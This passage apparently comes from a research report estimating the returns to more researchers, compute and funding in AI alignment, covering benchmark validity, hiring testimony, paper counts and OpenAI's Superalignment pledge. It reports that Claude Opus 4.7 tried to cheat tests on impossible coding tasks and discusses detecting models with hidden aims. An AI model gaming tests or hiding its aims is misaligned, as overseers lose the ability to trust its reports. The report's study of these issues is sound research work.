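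If alignment researchers share this preference, hiring like-minded people to work on an agenda will also add reviewers who like its work. The agenda's average rating could then rise with headcount even if the work didn't improve, which would be a damaging systematic bias.

### Benchmarks that track general capability

A benchmark replaces the reviewer with a fixed test, but the test may not measure what its name suggests. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked whether safety benchmarks mostly measure how capable a model is. They combined results from about a dozen tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score, using the weighting that best separated the models. That score accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in test results among 26 chat models. They then calculated the rank correlation between the capability score and each safety benchmark,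 with higher benchmark scores always meaning safer.

| Benchmark | Intended subject | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Scalable oversight | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Moral knowledge | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Matching human preferences | 0.79 |
| GPQA | Scalable oversight | 0.78 |
| Discrim-Eval | Bias in decisions | 0.33 |
| Three jailbreak tests | Resisting attempts to bypass safeguards | −0.28 to −0.43 |
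| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −0.67 |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks largely capture general capability and training compute. This can bias an estimate of returns in either direction. Suppose an agenda doubles its staff over two years while companies release much stronger models. Its truthfulness scores will probably rise even if the new staff achieve nothing, and its sycophancy scores may fall even if they do excellent work.

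The finding is less damaging to scalable oversight than it appears from the table. QuALITY and GPQA are sets of difficult questions, and a raw score on them measures how well a model answers. An oversight experiment can hold the models fixed and measure how much a new method helps a weak supervisor, for example by calculating the share of the weak-to-strong gap that the method recovers. Ren and colleagues reply that researchers tend to drop such controls once a benchmark becomes popular, citing image recognition, where later work abandoned measures that adjusted for capability. This is a reason to check each comparison, but it does not invalidate properly controlled experiments. Ren and colleagues did not test interpretability, so their results do not show whether SAE benchmarks are reliable.

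Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks to see whether tests with the same label rank models similarly. Capability tests usually did. Tests of refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content often had correlations near or below zero with others of the same kind. Whether a language model graded the answers was a better predictor of agreement between tests than their subject was. Desai and colleagues caution that low agreement does not necessarily mean the tests are bad, since a concept like bias may have several unrelated parts. Even so, an agenda could appear to advance or stall depending on which test its researchers chose.

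Scoring rules can also distort results. Wang and colleagues examined R-Judge, in which models judge whether records of agent behaviour are safe. A program that answered "unsafe" every time would score 0.69 on the benchmark's main measure, above five of the 21 models tested, because the measure gives no direct credit for recognising safe behaviour. AgentHarm scores agents on how little of a harmful task they complete, so an incompetent model can look safe. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reviewed 40 benchmarks and found that few weight failures by severity, so a team could raise its score by fixing many trivial failures and leaving the dangerous ones.

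### Errors that nobody detects

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that alignment research is prone to mistakes that look like successes to everyone who checks them. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, have answers that experts can verify. Fuzzy tasks lack clear criteria, though people do some of them well, such as telling whether a photograph contains a bus. The paper focuses on fuzzy tasks where human judgement is systematically flawed. One such task is deciding what today's tests imply about a much more capable model, since nobody can safely deploy a dangerous system to find out.

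When experts disagree about the quality of the output, adding reviewers who share a blind spot increases confidence in a wrong answer. AI systems that do research could make the problem worse, because training on human approval removes the mistakes people notice and leaves the ones they miss. These systems may also produce work too fast for anyone to check properly.

Counting papers can overstate progress even when each paper is sound, because their results may depend on the same assumption. Suppose, in another invented example, that ten papers each contribute a test with a 50 per cent chance of missing a model with a hidden aim. If the tests are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is 1 in 1,024. If there is also a 10 per cent chance that every test relies on the same false assumption and would miss the model regardless, the chance that all ten miss it is about 10 per cent. The first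 four tests alone would bring that chance down to about 16 per cent, so the last six add much less, but counting papers would give them the same weight per paper.

The paper mostly argues its case, though it also cites evidence that AI models misreport their work. When given impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time. These attempts were caught, so they show that AI researchers make serious errors, but they don't show how many go unnoticed.

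The argument still leaves room for some measurement. Anyone can check a proof or compute an SAE's reconstruction error, although it is harder to tell whether a lower error makes the SAE more useful. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is optimistic about automating work that researchers can evaluate through experiments and formal methods. For Carlsmith, how people can check the work matters more than how deep the thinking behind it is. Einstein's theory of relativity, for example, was a conceptual breakthrough that made predictions others could test.

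Researchers can also test how well people judge fuzzy work by using problems whose answers someone else already knows. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* suggests giving AI agents research problems that people solved after the agents' training data ends, or asking non-experts to judge work that experts can mark. It also proposes planting errors in a set of papers and counting how many of them reviewers find. If reviewers caught 60 of 100 planted errors and 30 genuine ones, a rough estimate would be 50 genuine errors, 20 of them undiscovered. That assumes the genuine errors are as easy to spot as the planted ones, which the paper doubts. Such tests can reveal that reviewers are unreliable, but good results give weaker assurance about their judgment on questions whose answers nobody knows.

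So the argument applies fully to claims that an agenda has made future AI systems safer, but much less to a claim that forty researchers find planted flaws faster than ten did.

### Estimates that both camps could use

Researchers can set milestones before expanding an agenda. Both camps might agree, for instance, that by 2028 its methods should identify the hidden aim in at least eight of ten models that another team has trained. Nobody could then redefine success after seeing the results. Even studies of measurement rarely make such firm commitments in advance. Wang and colleagues wrote down their hypotheses beforehand but without independent timestamps, and Huang registered an analysis plan only after fitting the models. But milestones favour agendas whose questions are already precise, and a handful of passes and failures gives too little data to estimate λ.

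Where no milestone is possible, a blind panel could rate older and newer work together without knowing the authors, the dates or the size of the team. Mixing the years keeps a gradual change in standards from being mistaken for a change in quality. The panel would need to be large. If its members agreed only as well as ICLR's reviewers did for 2027, the average ratings of two separate three-person panels would correlate at about 0.41, and each panel would need about 17 people to reach 0.8. Members should record their ratings before any discussion, and the organisers should publish each camp's average separately. Blinding cannot remove a preference for familiar ideas, because the panel can still see the ideas in the work.

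Held-out tests, which researchers do not see while developing a method, guard against methods that only exploit a benchmark. AI agents found methods that improved a model's scores on public safety benchmarks. Anthropic then tested the agents' best method for reducing deception in a separate audit with longer conversations and on a model 4.5 times larger, and it still helped. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that these tests are only proxies for misbehaviour in deployment. They add that benchmarks need revising as models improve, which makes scores harder to compare over the years as an agenda grows.

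If the camps still disagree about what matters, an analyst can report the result under each camp's weights. In the invented agenda, let a central paper count as 1 and vary the value of every other paper:

| Value of a non-central paper | Output before and after | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 | 1.16 |
| 1/3 | 9.3 to 36.7 | 0.99 |
| 1/10 | 5.6 to 14.5 | 0.69 |
| 1/20 | 4.8 to 9.75 | 0.51 |
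| 0 | 4 to 5 | 0.16 |
| −1/20 | 3.2 to 0.25 | −1.84 |

The elasticity stays above 0.5 unless a non-central paper is worth less than about a twentieth of a central one, so the camps can agree that hiring helped appreciably without agreeing on an exact weight. They would need to choose their weights before seeing the table, since otherwise each could pick the row it liked. The last row assumes that non-central papers do slight harm, because progress on one concept of alignment can set back another, as Jha, Švarc and Bagiński suggest. Under that assumption, quadrupling the staff eliminates most of the agenda's value.

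## What researchers and employers say is scarce

Most evidence about what alignment research lacks comes from asking the people who do it or hire for it. Weronika Żurek, who works on building up the AI safety field, gathered much of this testimony in late April 2026. She reviewed about three years of posts and documents, all she could find, on hiring needs and how people enter the field.

Żurek found plenty of junior technical researchers but a shortage of senior researchers who could supervise them. Research managers seemed especially hard to find. Most junior researchers enter through fellowships, short programmes in which experienced researchers mentor newcomers. Żurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to graduate from these in 2026, though she gives no calculation for this figure. Someone who spends three months on a fellowship is not a full-time equivalent (FTE), but the figure is still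 large compared with the 50 to 100 FTEs that Arb Research estimated for SAE work.

Żurek had been in AI safety for only four months, and she warns that a few people and organisations wrote much of what she read. Her evidence for the shortage of mentors comes mainly from two sets of interviews, one by the MATS fellowship and one by BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses. So her review and those interviews should not count as three independent findings.

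### What employers report

In late 2025, MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about talent needs, hiring constraints and skills gaps. John Teichman, who conducted the interviews, reports that each senior researcher can mentor only a limited number of juniors before quality suffers, so even organisations with money to spend turn away promising juniors and wait for people who need little supervision. Internal headcount rules stopped some larger organisations from growing when they had room to do so. Teichman describes the report as a synthesis of impressions and does not say how many interviewees held each view.

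In BlueDot Impact's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, more than ten hiring managers said they most wanted people who could own and lead work independently. Their organisations were small and could not match the salaries at big technology companies, so pay may have been part of why they had difficulty hiring.

Beth Barnes would like METR, the non-profit she founded to test what AI models can do and what risks they pose, to be many times larger. She says it can raise the funds but cannot find the people. METR has 35 staff and offers up to $503,000 a year, according to *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial site 金融界 that relayed a Business Insider interview. The salary offer is stronger evidence than an interview answer, since an employer who offers that much presumably thinks the right person is worth it. But METR probably competes with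 AI companies for the same people, so its salaries partly reflect what those skills are worth commercially. METR's work is also evaluating models, which is different from pursuing an alignment agenda.

One employer comes close to a claim about marginal returns. Farquhar and Shah (2026), in *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, write that with more people, Google DeepMind's AGI safety team could accelerate work like its recent output. They do not say by how much, and the team works on several agendas. They also mention substantial compute as a reason to join. That would fit a team with enough compute and too few people, but a recruitment post would be unlikely to mention a compute shortage even if there were one.

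These organisations may be right, but none had much reason to say that extra people would achieve little. MATS trains researchers, BlueDot's article ends by recommending its own course, and METR and Google DeepMind were hiring.

The kind of person an organisation lacks also seems to change as it grows. MATS conducted 31 interviews for *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams* (2024). Organisations with fewer than ten FTEs wanted people who could run experiments, while those with 10 to 30 also prioritised managers and communicators. The largest AI laboratories wanted experienced experimenters to clear a backlog of experiments. Wen and colleagues later made a similar complaint, that they have more research directions than researchers.

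### Shortages within interpretability

None of these interview reports splits its answers by agenda. *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (Garg, 2026) does sort the projects and mentors of four fellowships by research theme. This indicates what mentors want fellows to work on, but not which teams cannot find staff.

Job adverts from one large employer, Anthropic, give some evidence of what is scarce in interpretability. An early version of its *Research Engineer, Interpretability* advert followed the company's first major results with dictionary learning, the technique behind SAEs. In it, Anthropic described the main obstacle as the way models spread many concepts across the same numbers, and said this had changed from an open research question into mainly an engineering challenge. In a later advert for the same job, Anthropic wrote that "engineering and infrastructure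 have become a bottleneck" as the research matured.

The later advert asks for five to ten or more years of building software and requires no research experience. This is nearly the opposite of Africa's advice to put research taste ahead of implementation capacity. An advert for engineers is likely to stress the need for engineers, but both could be right if one large team has more good questions than it can build tools for, while other agendas have too few good questions.

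The advert could also be evidence of a shortage of compute. Anthropic trains its dictionaries across thousands of chips, and part of the job is to find and fix inefficiencies. An engineer who makes an experiment run on half the chips effectively doubles the compute available for it.

### Compute and the sorting of ideas

Researchers mentioned compute more often when an interviewer asked about limits in general. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 people from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. They asked whether AI would come to automate AI research and what might hinder it. Compute came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews and data in five. Some of the 11 thought further scaling would overcome the problem, so not all of them called compute the binding constraint.

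Fifteen of the 25 participants distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected ideas to be harder to automate. Two said the hard part is validation, because AI systems can easily produce many ideas but someone has to tell the good ones from the bad. Another participant called human time a key constraint on current progress and expected that constraint to disappear once models could evaluate their own answers well enough.

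The study is about AI research in general, and mostly about what could stop AI from taking over that research. An alignment agenda may need less compute than training a leading model. But validation is probably harder in alignment, where researchers disagree about which results count as progress.

The numbers are also uncertain. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and 25 took part, ten of whom came through personal contacts or other participants' recommendations. One researcher developed the categories alone, so nobody checked whether a second reader would have counted the same 11 interviews.

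### The question shapes the answer

A survey on a narrower subject produced a third ranking. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) asked 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics what had kept them from doing research with human participants. On a scale from 0 (no impact) to 4 (high impact), lack of time averaged 2.6, lack of funding 2.3 and lack of participants 1.8. Compute was not among the barriers they could rate.

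Costs help explain why funding ranked so high. One interviewee estimated that a computational paper costs under $1,000, while another had to abandon a study of people using AI that would have cost about $300,000. Bo and colleagues note that scalable oversight research can involve human participants, so a team working on it may face such costs when an SAE team does not.

| Source | Who answered | Subject of the questions | What they called scarce or limiting |
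|---|---|---|---|
| MATS Research | 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders | Talent and hiring | Senior people who can supervise |
| BlueDot Impact | More than 10 hiring managers | Hiring needs | People who can lead work independently |
| Field and colleagues | 25 AI researchers | Automating AI research | Compute (11 interviews), data (5) |
| Bo and colleagues | 93 AI safety and ethics researchers | Barriers to studies with people | Time, then funding, then participants |

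Hiring managers asked about hiring will name a kind of person, even if their organisation also lacks other things. None of the four teams asked managers to compare the effect of doubling researchers with the effect of doubling compute, a comparison that Cunningham and colleagues suggest.

Testimony is good evidence of delays that people notice. If managers at many organisations say they turn away promising juniors because nobody has time to supervise them, that probably happens. Their answers are much weaker evidence of how much one more person would add. Suppose a team has 100 worthwhile experiments on its list and runs the 20 most promising each year. The team feels understaffed because the list is long, but an extra researcher would run the 21st experiment, which could be worth almost as much as the 20th or almost nothing.

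### Why "we cannot hire enough" has two explanations

Teams can make the same complaint even if they would gain very different amounts from another junior researcher. For example, two teams might each have four senior researchers, each able to supervise three juniors. The first team has only six juniors because few applicants have the skills it needs, so a seventh would add a full person's work. The second team already has 12 juniors, so a thirteenth would add nothing or would take supervision away from the others. It needs another senior researcher, who would contribute their own work and could supervise three more juniors.

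Both managers would truthfully say they cannot hire enough researchers. But on the second team, another junior would add nothing, while another senior would add a great deal. Once supervision runs out, the elasticity of substitution between juniors and seniors is near zero. A single headcount, as in the Jones law, hides this difference because it treats all researchers as one input.

Evidence from outside the field suggests a shortage of research direction rather than of people to do the research. *How much technical talent is there?* (Schons, Bermejo and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 1,100 people with machine learning research skills worked at 403 consultancies, with an 80 per cent interval from roughly 250 to 3,200. The estimate is based on scoring CVs, a method that can fail badly. It found only nine such people among Anthropic's 2,000 employees.

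Their practical test is more convincing. In a three-day trial, eight firms had to implement a method for removing knowledge from a model in stages and connect it to existing evaluation code. Three earned a recommendation for technical safety work, and two earned a conditional one. But even the highly competent firms preferred to have an outside "vision holder", such as a senior alignment researcher, specify the outcomes and take responsibility for the research direction. Money could therefore buy some capacity to run experiments, but each contract would still need some of a senior researcher's time.

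Experience alone does not seem to fill the gap either. In *New talent is coming to AI safety. What happens next?*, 13 people who averaged 15 years of professional experience called entering AI safety the most complicated career change they had made. They came from technology, policy, law and other fields, so few may have been suited to supervising research. Still, employers who ask for senior people apparently want a particular kind of experience that few people outside the field have had the chance to gain.

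A supervisor shortage can also shrink if juniors become supervisors. A junior who slows a team down this year may be mentoring others in four years, so the return to hiring depends on when someone measures it. Interviews about current vacancies cover only the early slowdown.

### Hiring records that could test the claims

Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist who audited the field's talent programmes, had seen no public test of whether AI safety lacks talent or the capacity to absorb it. She proposes collecting hiring data that should differ with the type of shortage: how long vacancies stay open, how often employers re-advertise them, how many people apply per hire, and why searches fail.

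| Measure | Capable researchers are scarce | Supervisors are scarce | Headcount rules bind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time vacancies stay open | Long at every level | Long for senior posts; few junior posts open | Short, because few posts open |
| Re-advertised posts | Common at every level | Common for senior posts | Rare |
| Good applicants per hire | Few | Many juniors, few seniors | Many |
| Reasons for failed searches | Nobody had the skills | Candidates needed too much guidance | Management withdrew the post |

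Published vacancy counts cannot replace these data. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) found 69 open roles at eight AI safety organisations on 17 June 2026. Only 6 per cent were open to people early in their careers, and 46 per cent had explicitly senior titles. These figures are consistent with a shortage of supervisors, but the senior titles include posts such as chief of staff. Employers also fill many senior research jobs without advertising them.

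A count of open posts on one day also doesn't show whether jobs are hard to fill or employers hire often. In a steady market, the number of open posts equals the number that open each month multiplied by the average number of months each stays open. Sixty open posts could mean employers create 60 a month and take a month to fill each, or create five a month and take a year to fill each.

In *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI*, Żurek (2026) analysed three years of adverts from the job board of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. Research skills appeared in 43 per cent of the adverts, but research combined with management appeared in only 4 per cent. If research managers are hard to find, the low figure might mean that organisations need few of them or recruit them through personal contacts. Żurek could not tell whether a repeated advert meant a failed search or a second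 job, and the board's labels do not distinguish between alignment agendas.

Applicant numbers can also mislead. GovAI's *Hiring Associate*, a job advert from an AI governance organisation, mentions finding the top 30 candidates among 15,000 applications. That is 500 applications per place, but we cannot tell from this ratio whether the 31st candidate was nearly as good as the 30th. Thomas-Walters suggests asking hiring managers, when they hire, who else reached the final round and what they would have done if the chosen candidate had not applied. If most would have hired the runner-up with little regret, people with those skills are not scarce.

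Nobody appears to have published vacancy durations, re-advertisement rates, applicants per hire or reasons for failed searches for any alignment agenda. Even complete figures would measure how hard it is to find people, not how much they would add. A team could get closer to measuring what people add by recording which projects waited while a post was empty and whether they moved faster once someone filled it.

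## Growth in researchers, funding and papers

Comparing changes in headcount with changes in output is a more direct way to learn what extra researchers add. Technical AI safety looks like a good case because its headcount roughly doubled between 2022 and 2025, while its papers at three leading conferences increased about fifteenfold. If hiring caused the growth in papers, the returns to extra researchers were very large.

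### Counting the researchers

The headcounts come from two posts by Stephen McAleese. For *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022), McAleese listed organisations working to reduce existential risk from AI and used staff pages, answers from employees, publication records and LinkedIn to estimate how many people at each did technical research full-time. The total was 277, which McAleese rounded to 300. *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* (2023) reworked these figures and gave a mean of 267, with a 90 per cent range of 110 to 552.

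*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) lists 70 organisations and estimates that the 67 still active had 604 full-time-equivalent staff. The figure for each organisation is "an intuitive guess" informed by staff pages and published work.

The two totals imply 2.2-fold growth, but the lists cover different kinds of people. The 2022 total includes 80 people under "Other", such as independent researchers, students and fellowship participants whom McAleese found on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site. The 2025 list has hardly any such people. Leaving those 80 out of the 2022 total raises the growth to threefold.

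Taking both years from the 2025 list puts growth at only 1.6-fold, since the organisations on it that existed in 2022 have 386 FTEs. But the list uses each organisation's current size for every earlier year, so it counts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind as far back as 2010. When a reader objected, McAleese agreed that this makes the early figures too high.

Another reader noticed that McAleese keeps revising past figures upward, and suggested that the current count might need to rise by 50 to 100 per cent. An undercount of the same proportion every year would not change the growth rate. But the list would understate growth if it captured a shrinking share of the field, and the paper counts suggest that it does.

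In the 2025 list, organisations in the interpretability category have 122 FTEs in total. Anthropic accounts for 40 of them because McAleese puts all of its safety staff in that category. Google DeepMind's interpretability team is instead listed under "Misc technical AI safety research". Arb Research's ranges for just two parts of interpretability, sparse coding and reverse engineering, add up to 150 to 300 FTEs. The 2025 list also puts scalable oversight under the miscellaneous heading, so it gives no separate figure for it.

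### Counting the papers

A 2026 count covers every paper accepted since 2019 at the machine learning conferences ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, classified each paper by its title and abstract as AI safety, reliability and explanation, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. It classified 2,328 of the 55,794 papers as AI safety.

| Year | Papers on safety | Safety's share | All papers accepted |
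|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 26 | 0.7% | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 31 | 0.7% | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 48 | 1.0% | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 8.3% | 11,979 |

The count was published with the classifier's reasoning for every paper but no error rate. The nearest substitute is a second count, from a study of how rarely safety research deals with racial harm. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used DeepSeek models to sort 69,290 papers from ten conferences into nearly the same four classes, and found 34 safety papers in 2020, 160 in 2023, 580 in 2024 and 1,282 in 2025. Because the two counts use such similar methods, their similar growth is weak confirmation of either.

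Silva had a model from a different family repeat the work on a sample of papers. The two models agreed on whether to keep a paper as safety or ethics research 98 per cent of the time. They agreed on whether safety or ethics was central to a kept paper 85 per cent of the time, but much of that agreement could have happened by chance because most papers passed this test. One of the study's authors then judged the 30 papers that the models had disagreed about keeping. The main model was wrong on 18 of them, and each time it had kept a paper it should have dropped.

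The two models may also share some mistakes, and even a low error rate could distort the growth figures. Suppose the classifier wrongly labels one in every 200 non-safety papers as safety research. About 25 of the 48 papers counted as safety research in 2022 would then be errors, but only about 58 of the 744 in 2025. True growth would be closer to thirtyfold than to the measured fifteenfold.

The definition of safety matters even more. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) used a broader definition and counted 6,442 safety and ethics papers at twelve conferences from 2020 to 2025. Silva matched 1,882 of the papers it called safety and found that only 27 per cent met the narrower definition. Silva classified most of the others as reliability or general machine learning.

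The two narrow counts also divide the subject differently:

| Topic | Three conferences, 2019–2026 | Ten conferences, 2020–2025 (Silva) |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 761 |
| Alignment training | 457 | 398 |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | 127 |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) | 286 | 422 |
| Safeguards | 199 | 124 |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | 113 |
| Scheming and deception | 34 | 14 |
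| Control (limiting the harm an untrusted model can do) | 9 | 2 |

The combined total for robustness and red-teaming is similar in both columns, 584 and 549, but the classifiers divided it differently between the two topics. An estimate of returns for either topic alone would depend on how the two are separated.

Counting conference papers also misses a lot of alignment work, which often appears as preprints, reports and blog posts. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* (2026) searched more widely, following citations from about 350 papers to find close to 4,000. The author, a newcomer to the field, thought most of the papers were not substantive.

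### Papers per researcher

The formula used earlier for the invented agenda, with papers per year as the output, gives this input elasticity λ for 2022 to 2025:

ln(744/48) / ln(604/277) = 2.74 / 0.78 = 3.5

That is far above the usual expectation of less than 1. It would mean that doubling the number of researchers multiplies their output by 11. Annual papers per researcher would have risen sevenfold in three years, from 0.17 to 1.23.

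The result moves a great deal with the choice of data:

| Data used | Growth in papers | Growth in FTEs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both counts as published | 15.5 times | 2.2 times | 3.5 |
| Both FTE figures from the 2025 list | 15.5 times | 1.6 times | 6.1 |
| "Other" left out of the 2022 FTEs | 15.5 times | 3.1 times | 2.4 |
| Safety's share of accepted papers | 6.3 times | 2.2 times | 2.4 |

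Uncertainty about the 2022 headcount widens the range further. The ratio is 1.6 if the true headcount was 110, the bottom of the reworked range, and 30 if it was 552.

The main problem is that the two counts cover different people. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a known safety organisation or funder behind them. By 2026, only 150 of the 954 papers with retrievable text did, so about 84 per cent came from elsewhere, largely from people McAleese's list was not meant to include. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) compared selected universities and companies from January 2020 to March 2025, and found 438 academic papers on safety and reliability against 255 corporate ones. If the 744 papers of 2025 had five authors each, their author lists would have 3,720 entries in total, six times McAleese's headcount. Many of those authors would be students or professors who spent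 a few months on the subject.

Relabelling also adds to the growth. Under Silva's rules, a paper about fooling an image classifier counts as reliability research, while a paper about fooling a language model counts as safety research. A group that switched from image classifiers to language models after ChatGPT appeared would enter the safety count without hiring anyone or changing its specialism much. Papers on attacking or constraining models rose from about 6 in 2020 to about 770 in 2025, an increase that accounts for three-fifths of all the growth Silva found.

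The conferences have grown too. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, counted 2,445 accepted papers at five major conferences in 2017, 8,733 in 2022 and 19,800 in 2025. Accepted papers at the three conferences in the safety count rose 2.5-fold from 2022 to 2025. Measuring safety papers as a share of all accepted papers, instead of counting them, removes this effect and lowers the ratio to 2.4.

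The effect of AI help is harder to measure. According to Silva's paper, Claude Opus 5.5 found related work, edited text and helped review code, and such help probably lets many researchers finish more papers. But it cannot explain most of the growth. Even if it doubled every author's output, it would account for only about a quarter of the log growth (0.69 of 2.74). The sharpest jump, from 101 papers in 2023 to 370 in 2024, also came when AI agents could do much less research than they can now.

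These corrections can bring the ratio down to 1.03 if an analyst uses safety's share of papers, leaves "Other" out of the 2022 headcount and assumes that AI doubled each author's output, but another analyst could defend a ratio of 6. We cannot tell from the data whether an extra researcher adds more or less than the previous one did, even if every paper is equally valuable.

McAleese had tried to answer the question with theory. According to Lotka's law, a pattern in publication records, the number of people who write X papers falls as a power of X. McAleese fitted the law to posts on the Alignment Forum, doubled the number of contributors, and found that total output doubled too. The number of contributors multiplies every term in the formula, so the calculation assumes that λ is 1 instead of testing it. McAleese added that more posts need not mean faster progress, and that newcomers help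 most when a problem can be split into parts.

### The same calculation for interpretability

The comparison works no better when limited to interpretability, even though the people and papers then cover the same subject. Silva's percentages imply about 19 interpretability papers in 2020 and 417 in 2025, but McAleese's list has no interpretability organisation founded before 2021. The 2020 headcount on that list is therefore zero, so logarithmic growth in headcount from that year can't be calculated. People were doing interpretability work in 2020 at universities and at OpenAI, but those institutions are under other headings in the list.

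Starting in 2022 avoids the zero. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) searched for publications with the keyword "mechanistic interpretability", the branch that tries to reverse-engineer a network's internal computations, and found 3 in 2022, 9 in 2023 and 23 in 2024. McAleese's interpretability organisations grew from 57 to 122 FTEs between 2022 and 2024, so the ratio of log growth in papers to log growth in FTEs is 2.7. Because the 2022 count is so small, one more paper that year would lower the ratio to 2.3, and one fewer would raise it to 3.2.

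The keyword also misses most of the agenda. Khanbayov and Kurban found 100 papers on mechanistic interpretability at their five conferences in 2025, about a quarter of Silva's count of interpretability papers at ten conferences. The two sets of conferences overlap heavily, so most of the difference must come from different definitions of interpretability. The calculation cannot be done for scalable oversight, because only its papers can be counted, not its researchers.

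### Whether ideas turn over more slowly in large fields

Even if twice as many researchers wrote twice as many papers, the extra papers might do little to change what anyone works on. Johan Chu and James Evans (2021) examined this in *Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, using about 90 million papers in 241 subjects.

"Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science" (Chu and Evans, 2021) compared each subject's 50 most-cited papers from one year to the next. In subjects producing about 1,000 papers a year, the correlation between consecutive years' rankings was 0.25, so the leading papers changed often. At 100,000 papers a year it was 0.74. Citations also became more concentrated as subjects grew. In electrical and electronic engineering, the top 1 per cent of papers received 8.6 per cent of citations when the field published 10,000 papers a year, and 16.7 per cent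 when it published 100,000.

Chu and Evans think readers and reviewers have too many new papers to read, so they rely on well-known work, and promising new ideas have trouble getting attention. However, the study is observational, and large fields differ from small ones in other ways. Many are older, and may have fewer easy discoveries left. A stable list of famous papers could also mean that researchers have found the right foundations for their field.

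Alignment should not have this problem yet, judging by its size alone. It had 1,282 papers at ten conferences in 2025, which is at the small end of the range, though three more doublings would take it past 10,000. A single agenda is smaller still. But alignment papers compete for reviewers with the rest of machine learning, which is a very large field. If the overload comes from the conferences, it could affect even an interpretability agenda of a few hundred people.

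### OpenAI's pledge of a fifth of its compute

A sudden change in one input is more informative than years in which all inputs grew together. If a team's compute suddenly multiplies while its staff stays the same, its later work provides some evidence about the return to compute.

OpenAI appeared to announce such a change on 5 July 2023, when *Introducing Superalignment* committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to aligning AI systems much smarter than people. A new team led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike would aim to solve the core technical problems within four years. The team planned to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, then use large amounts of compute to scale up that researcher's work. The plan included scalable oversight and automated interpretability.

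*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the Superalignment team's work, who said that its compute budget never came close to the promised 20% and that managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left, and OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its remaining staff of about 25. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

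Nobody had agreed on what the pledge meant. One source told Kahn that it could have meant 20 per cent in each of four years, 5 per cent a year, or 1 or 2 per cent at first with most of the compute in the fourth year. The pledge was also a share of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, not of its later total. If the company's total compute tripled in a year, 5 per cent of the 2023 amount would be 1.7 per cent of the new total. daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, a summary of a *New Yorker* investigation, puts the team's actual share at 1 to 2 per cent.

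So the episode is a poor test of what compute adds. The large increase did not happen, and even if it had, the number of staff would not have stayed fixed, because OpenAI was recruiting for the team at the same time. Kahn's sources also disagreed about when the shortage began. Five said it worsened after Sutskever and the rest of the board tried to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, while another said the team had been short of compute from the start.

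The team's results offer little to measure either. In December 2023 the team published its experiments on weak-to-strong supervision, the set-up that Wen and colleagues later gave to AI agents. A large OpenAI study of SAEs, which Sutskever and Leike co-wrote, came out in June 2024, after the team had ended, so counting papers by date would place it outside the team's lifetime.

Its closure did not cleanly remove an input from the agenda. Holmes reported in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that OpenAI said it had folded the researchers into its wider research arm. Leike joined Anthropic the same month to continue working on scalable oversight and automated alignment research. His departure was a loss for OpenAI, but for the agenda it mostly moved his work to another company.

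The episode is still useful as testimony. One source said the shortage had held back the team's more ambitious ideas, which suggests that compute can be the binding constraint even inside one of the world's best-equipped AI companies. The refused requests, which OpenAI has not published, would be better evidence than the interviews. Each one presumably described an experiment and the compute it needed, so OpenAI could in principle work out what the team would have tried with twice the chips.

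### Funding rounds since 2025

A more recent sudden increase in funding came from the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, which opened in July 2025 with £15 million and offered grants of up to £1 million, along with access to computing resources. By February 2026, after OpenAI, Microsoft and others joined, the fund had grown to £27 million and had selected about 60 projects in eight countries.

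The fund is large for such a small field, but it can't be used to measure the returns to a single agenda or input. Its research areas range from complexity theory and game theory to interpretability and the monitoring of AI systems, and it provides grants and compute together. Split equally among 60 projects, £27 million would be £450,000 each, perhaps enough for a few researchers for a year or two. Many recipients already worked at universities, so some of the money will redirect existing researchers instead of adding new ones.

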